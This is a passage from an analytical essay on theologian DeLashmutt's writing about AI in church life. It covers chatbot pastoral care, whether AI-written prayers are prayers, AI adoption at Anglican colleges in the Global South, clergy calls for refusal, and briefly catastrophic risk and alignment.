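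DeLashmutt expects that people will talk to chatbots at three in the morning. He says the heart of pastoral care is sitting at a bedside and sharing silence. A chatbot cannot do either, but at that hour there is often nobody else to talk to. He does not say whether a church should discourage people from using chatbots, recommend one or try to keep a person on call.

He also warns that AI especially threatens white-collar work, and that this shows how much churches have taken white-collar life for granted. He wants the church to support people who lose their place. Virginia Theological Seminary's research institute maintains an Episcopal chatbot, EpiscoBot (formerly AskCathy), which can produce the bulletin for a Sunday service. At the same conference, Victoria Linner, a 27-year-old student at the seminary, asked whether a real Cathy who used to produce the bulletin would now be out of a job.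 DeLashmutt's talk did not address the jobs that churches, as employers, might cut themselves.

### Whether an AI-written prayer is a prayer

In November 2025, DeLashmutt wrote an essay for Religion News Service, *Who wrote this prayer?*, about a question from a webinar. Someone had read moving AI-written prayers that comforted a person they loved, and asked whether these were really prayers.

He makes two claims in reply. The first is that a prayer's holiness does not depend on whether its author is holy or a biological creature. Christians nearly always pray in borrowed words, such as the Psalms or the collects (short set prayers) of Thomas Cranmer's sixteenth-century prayer book. Even spontaneous prayer is a gift, because Paul wrote that the Spirit intercedes for people "with sighs too deep for words". The church has also adopted outside language before, as when early Christians used the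 Greek term *Logos* for Christ. DeLashmutt would therefore test a prayer by whether it leads towards humility, compassion and truth or towards vanity and domination. His second claim is that only "persons in communion" can pray.

The two claims are compatible if "prayer" can mean either a text or the act of addressing God. A machine can produce the text, but a person has to perform the act. The words in the question became a prayer when somebody prayed them, just as one of Cranmer's collects does. DeLashmutt comes close to this distinction when he writes that prayer is never merely text, but he does not separate the two meanings. At the end he writes that God answers prayers from anyone "(or anything)" willing to speak words of grace, which seems to give the machine a part in the praying after all.

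His main doctrinal support is also weak. He adapts the principle of *ex opere operato*, which he explains as meaning that sacraments work in themselves and not through the intentions of those who perform them. The principle means that a minister's bad character does not invalidate a sacrament, but Catholic teaching still requires a human minister who intends to do what the church does. In *A Disembodied Gospel*, Morin, a Catholic priest, imagines a chatbot with perfect theology and endless patience that hears confessions, and points out that every instructed Catholic knows it could not absolve anyone. Anglicans need not follow him on confession, but the principle still applies only where there is a minister, however unworthy. DeLashmutt's case is stronger without it, since the borrowed prayers already show that people can pray words they did not write.

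Three months earlier, Koons (2025), an Episcopal priest, had published a more serious objection in *The priesthood of all chatbots?*, after watching a webinar presenter pray aloud a text that AskCathy had just composed. He found the prayer orthodox and conceded that the Spirit is free to use such a text, but he distinguished this freedom from God's promise that the Spirit prays within human hearts. He also argued that an AI prayer is "written precisely by nobody", whereas someone who prays Cranmer's words is in communion with Cranmer, a fellow Christian.

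DeLashmutt could reply that many old prayers are anonymous. Koons would presumably say that an unknown Christian is still a Christian. Koons has also considered the reply that the machine draws on prayers that people wrote, and answers that it hides their origin, so no particular soul is left to commune with. His answer seems right and is a good reason to prefer a human author, but it does not show that a person who prays the machine's words has failed to pray.

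### The view from Manila

In the summer of 2026 DeLashmutt gave a keynote in Metro Manila at a meeting of the Colleges and Universities of the Anglican Communion, an international network. *The AI ethics debate looks different from Manila* (DeLashmutt, 2026) begins with his daughter's graduation from an American college, where the audience booed mentions of AI. He took the booing as a sign of conscience. At the conference he heard people from poorer institutions speak about AI with hope.

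The organisers had surveyed 30 leaders from 12 countries. North Americans worried most about the environment and about what AI might do to higher education. Respondents from the Global South more often raised cost, infrastructure and fair access. Of the 30 institutions, 24 already used AI in teaching and learning, and 20 encouraged students to use it with guidance. DeLashmutt admits that the survey is small and that nearly half the respondents came from India. The survey also measured what institutions do, not whether students learn more.

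DeLashmutt's argument rests more on stories than on numbers. Staff at Women's Christian College in Chennai described students using AI to make teaching materials for language communities that have few of them. He paraphrases a colleague from Kenya as saying that what looks like a shortcut to one person may be the only path open to another. DeLashmutt infers that refusing AI can become "a luxury good". Well-endowed universities can do without it because they have libraries, specialist staff and time, often thanks to colonial wealth. He does not excuse the water and electricity AI uses, the hidden labour behind it or the taking of other people's work. But smartphones and cloud storage have nearly all the same supply chains, and he distrusts moral arguments that single out one technology.

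Bender and Muldowney (2026) attack both lines of reasoning in *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”*, though they don't name DeLashmutt. They accept that people have real unmet needs, but deny that this shows AI meets them or is worth its harms. They call the charge of hypocrisy "whataboutism". That criticism only partly applies to DeLashmutt, who says outright that the harms of other technologies do not excuse AI's. The criticism about unmet needs is harder for him to answer, because he offers examples of promising use but no evidence of results.

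Another concern is whose knowledge AI would bring to poorer colleges. Religion News Service's *To adopt AI or resist it?* (2026) describes AI as part of a "digital empire" that extracts knowledge and decides whose stories count. DeLashmutt grants that biased AI systems may deepen inequality, and hopes that students can learn to find the biases. To do that, they would need other books and teachers to check the AI against, which poor colleges are short of. Still, he is right that a ban would also disadvantage people, and that those people are rarely at the meetings where wealthy institutions discuss it.

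### Refusal and imitation

Some clergy want no AI in church work at all. Morin extends his argument from confession to sermons and then to the parish bulletin. He says the church's actions are acts of love between embodied people, and a parish that pursues efficiency may slowly forget this. DeLashmutt would agree with much of this, since he also puts bodily presence at the centre of ministry. But DeLashmutt usually replies to people who fear new media that the church has always used them, from letters to radio. Morin's answer is that a commentary gives a priest material to think through, whereas AI takes over that thinking. This answer works for sermons, where DeLashmutt has nearly the same fear.

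It works less well for the bulletin, where Morin admits there may be no obvious harm. In *Is Using AI in Ministry Morally Defensible At All?*, Levenstrong (2026), an Episcopal priest in San Francisco, notes that the claim that no minister may use these tools is very broad, so a defender only has to show that some uses are faithful under some conditions. Levenstrong also shares DeLashmutt's suspicion of people who condemn AI while driving cars and flying. Even Koons, who would keep AI out of prayer and preaching, would happily let it handle bulletins and attendance records. A total ban therefore looks too strong, but DeLashmutt's third principle gives Morin some support, because office software is the kind of tool people stop noticing.

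Another objection to his central position is that if machines can imitate intelligence, they may also imitate presence. His own stories suggest that they already do. The deans felt that the poem was addressed to them, and the Babel sermon opens with a caller who briefly believes that someone is on the line. Calvary Memphis' *Indwelling of the Divine* describes Justin Lester, a pastor in the San Francisco Bay Area who has built a "digital twin" of himself to help in his ministry. Mere Orthodoxy's *How AI Calculators Become Our Companions* complains that Anthropic now trains its chatbot to be a "brilliant friend" and that some users have given their chatbots pet names.

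DeLashmutt can answer that presence means a body in the room. A twin on a screen has no body, and a convincing robot would still not be a fellow creature who can suffer and die. This answer preserves his definition, but General's students spend most of the year online, and he defends both that arrangement and livestreamed worship. He therefore needs to explain how far two people can be present to each other through a screen. And when he says that the future of ministry is presence, he can only be saying what ministry ought to be, since lonely people may still prefer a patient machine to a priest.

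The sermon suggests a better defence. In it, DeLashmutt says that people are human because God addresses them, and because of communion and the ability to give themselves away in love. Being addressed by God is not a skill, so no machine can match it by improving. This defence will not persuade unbelievers, and even believers may ask how anyone knows whom God addresses. People at Faithful Futures did discuss whether a humanlike AI could be baptised.

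### Catastrophic risk, alignment and regulation

DeLashmutt's writing on AI is about harms already happening or close at hand: bias, pollution, exploited labour, lost jobs and weakened thinking. In the Minneapolis talk, the Babel sermon, the January commentary and the essays on prayer and Manila, he does not discuss whether AI could cause a catastrophe, or alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. He calls for "a genuinely global ethics of AI", but proposes no law or treaty and does not say what governments should do.

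On the day DeLashmutt spoke, Lorenzo Lebrija of Virginia Theological Seminary led a discussion of AI that could perform any intellectual task a human can. Paulsen reported that Lebrija described extreme scenarios ending in the end of humanity and asked whether the church should speak against that course. Nicholas Knisely, the bishop of Rhode Island, was not particularly worried about doomsday in his lifetime. The programme for the Manila meeting where DeLashmutt also spoke, Trinity University of Asia's *CUAC 12th International Triennial Conference*, described AI as something that might develop itself through its own decisions. DeLashmutt's essay from Manila does not discuss this possibility. In August he wrote about the trip again in *Dr. DeLashmutt and his trip to Quezon City* (2026), saying that one of the week's most meaningful lessons came at Morning Prayer, when he found himself beside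 the grave marker of a General graduate who had taught there for decades.

DeLashmutt's remark that the risk is not machines becoming human leaves open how dangerous AI might be, since a machine could be very dangerous without being human. His moderate view of AI in church also doesn't commit him to a moderate view of AI in general. Levenstrong defends today's products as tools that ministers can use with care, but would restrict superintelligent AI and sees good reasons to stop the race to build more capable systems. DeLashmutt could take the same position, because he denies that technology is an inevitable force. GCUT would need more work first, because a theory of use assumes that somebody is using the tool and explains little about a system that acts on its own.
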